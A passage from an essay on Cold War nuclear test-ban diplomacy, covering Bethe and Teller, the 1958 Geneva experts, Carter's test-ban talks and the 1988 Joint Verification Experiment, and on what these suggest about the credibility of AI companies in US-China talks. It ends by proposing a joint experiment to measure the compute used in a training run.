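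Oppenheimer concluded that the Baruch Plan had been "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Summerscales writes that Oppenheimer also accused American politicians of calling for openness while guarding nuclear secrets.

### Bethe, Teller and the Geneva experts

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during World War II. In 1950 he publicly opposed building a hydrogen bomb, but he helped develop it after Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. By the late 1950s he was advising President Eisenhower and arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Teller, who had helped found a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted testing to continue. In June 1957 he and two colleagues told Eisenhower that further tests could produce weapons with almost no radioactive fallout. He also argued that the Soviet Union could cheat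 on a ban without anyone noticing.

Both men knew how to build the weapon, so Moscow could not tell from their expertise whose advice Eisenhower would take. But American and Soviet scientists could study together whether cheating would go unnoticed, because that was partly a technical question.

On 1 July 1958 scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to study how nuclear tests could be detected from the traces they leave, including sound waves, radioactive debris and tremors in the ground. After seven weeks they agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships, backed by inspections of suspicious sites, would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to about 5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban. By early November the United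 States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, and the pause lasted almost three years.

American tests that October soon cast doubt on the scientists' agreement. They suggested that underground explosions produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. Soviet officials suspected the Americans of reopening a settled question. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. In theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, so a 20-kiloton test might look smaller than a tenth of a kiloton.

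Bethe checked the theory and found it sound. In late 1959 he had to explain it to Soviet scientists in Geneva, which he later said had embarrassed him because it implied that the Russians would cheat on a massive scale. This is some of the best evidence that Bethe was honest, because he wanted a ban and still presented one of the strongest technical arguments against it. Soviet physicists could check his calculation whatever they thought of his motives.

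The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where detection was hardest. The two governments had failed to agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Nikita Khrushchev apparently believed that Washington would settle for about three, partly because of informal conversations with American officials and scientists. He felt deceived when it did not. A Chinese official could make the same mistake after a friendly talk with an AI company's researchers, who have even less authority to speak for Washington.

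### The laboratory directors who lobbied Carter

President Jimmy Carter began talks on a complete test ban in 1977, and the Soviet Union made concessions. It agreed to stop using nuclear explosions for civil engineering while a ban was in force, and it accepted in principle seismic stations on its territory.

In June 1978 the directors of the two weapons laboratories, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, met President Carter and told him that without nuclear tests, nobody could be sure the country's weapons would keep working. Norris Bradbury, who had directed Los Alamos before Agnew, and two other experienced weapons scientists wrote to Carter that inspections and non-nuclear tests would be enough. That year Carter shortened his proposed test ban from an indefinite period to three years, and the talks never produced a treaty.

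Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind. He may have exaggerated, because the armed forces also opposed the ban, and Carter needed their support to get another arms treaty through the Senate. But to Soviet leaders, it would have looked as if their country had made concessions and the people who built American weapons had then persuaded the president to offer less. Chinese leaders could reasonably fear the same if they agreed to limits on AI while American companies kept lobbying against the American side of the bargain.

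### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but President Reagan declined. The next year the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, helped arrange the agreement, and American seismologists began work there within weeks. Private scientists got a kind of access that American negotiators had sought for decades, although it suited Gorbachev to show that he had nothing to hide.

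The governments then conducted the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The size of Soviet tests was hard to estimate, partly because differences in geology make an explosion of a given size shake the ground differently in Nevada and in Kazakhstan.

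Each country therefore invited the other to measure one of its explosions. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and they calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. Comparing that figure with readings from distant seismic stations helped both sides interpret other tests. The two countries agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

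The scientists stayed in touch. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992. In February of that year, two months after the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. Yuli Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet bomb, told the director of Los Alamos that he had been waiting 40 years for this. The laboratories later ran physics experiments together and protected Russian nuclear material from theft. After two decades, most of this cooperation ended when relations between the governments broke down over Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

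### What Soviet officials could check

Soviet officials took American scientists most seriously when they could verify claims without relying on anyone's sincerity. Soviet physicists could check the calculations in Geneva, and in 1988 they brought their own instruments to Nevada. Repeated contact with people who had influence in Moscow, such as Velikhov and Mikhailov, also helped. Political conditions still determined when the scientists' work affected policy. Khrushchev agreed to the 1963 treaty after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race.

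AI companies are harder to believe than these scientists. Bethe worked for a university and, during the war, for a laboratory that a university ran for the government. He had no financial stake in the hydrogen bomb and nothing to sell to the American or Soviet government. Altman and Amodei run companies that sell the technology they warn about, and they lobby in their companies' names. Not all the scientists were neutral, though, since a complete ban would have ended much of the work at Agnew's laboratory.

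Bethe and Teller also argued for different policies, so a Soviet official could treat one as a possible partner and the other as an opponent. A single AI company often calls for both cooperation and competition. A Chinese scientist might work on safety with researchers at Anthropic while the company wanted Washington to cut off his supply of chips.

The executives on Lilienthal's board are a weaker precedent than they appear for companies willing to put a technology under international control, because their companies had little to lose. In 1946 they endorsed a plan to give an international authority the most dangerous parts of the new nuclear industry, which had almost no private customers at the time. OpenAI also had little to lose in 2018, when it promised to help a safer competitor.

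Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, compare early nuclear diplomacy with AI and list several other differences. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, additional nuclear weapons add less to its security, but AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful. Monitors can also detect the seismic waves from a nuclear test in another country, while training a model produces none. Both differences make a deal on AI harder, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the nuclear negotiations are a single case that could have gone differently.

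AI companies have more control over their technology than the weapons scientists had. Bethe could not stop the hydrogen bomb by refusing to work on it, and Szilard could only petition. A company can delay its own model or admit inspectors, so Beijing can learn more from a company's choices than from a scientist's.

With approval from both governments, an American and a Chinese company could try a small version of the 1988 experiment. Each would train a modest model and let the other's engineers measure, with their own equipment, how much computing power the training used. The engineers would then compare their measurements with the host's records to find out how accurately an outsider can measure a training run. Neither company would have to reveal how its model worked, just as neither government had to reveal its bomb's design in 1988.
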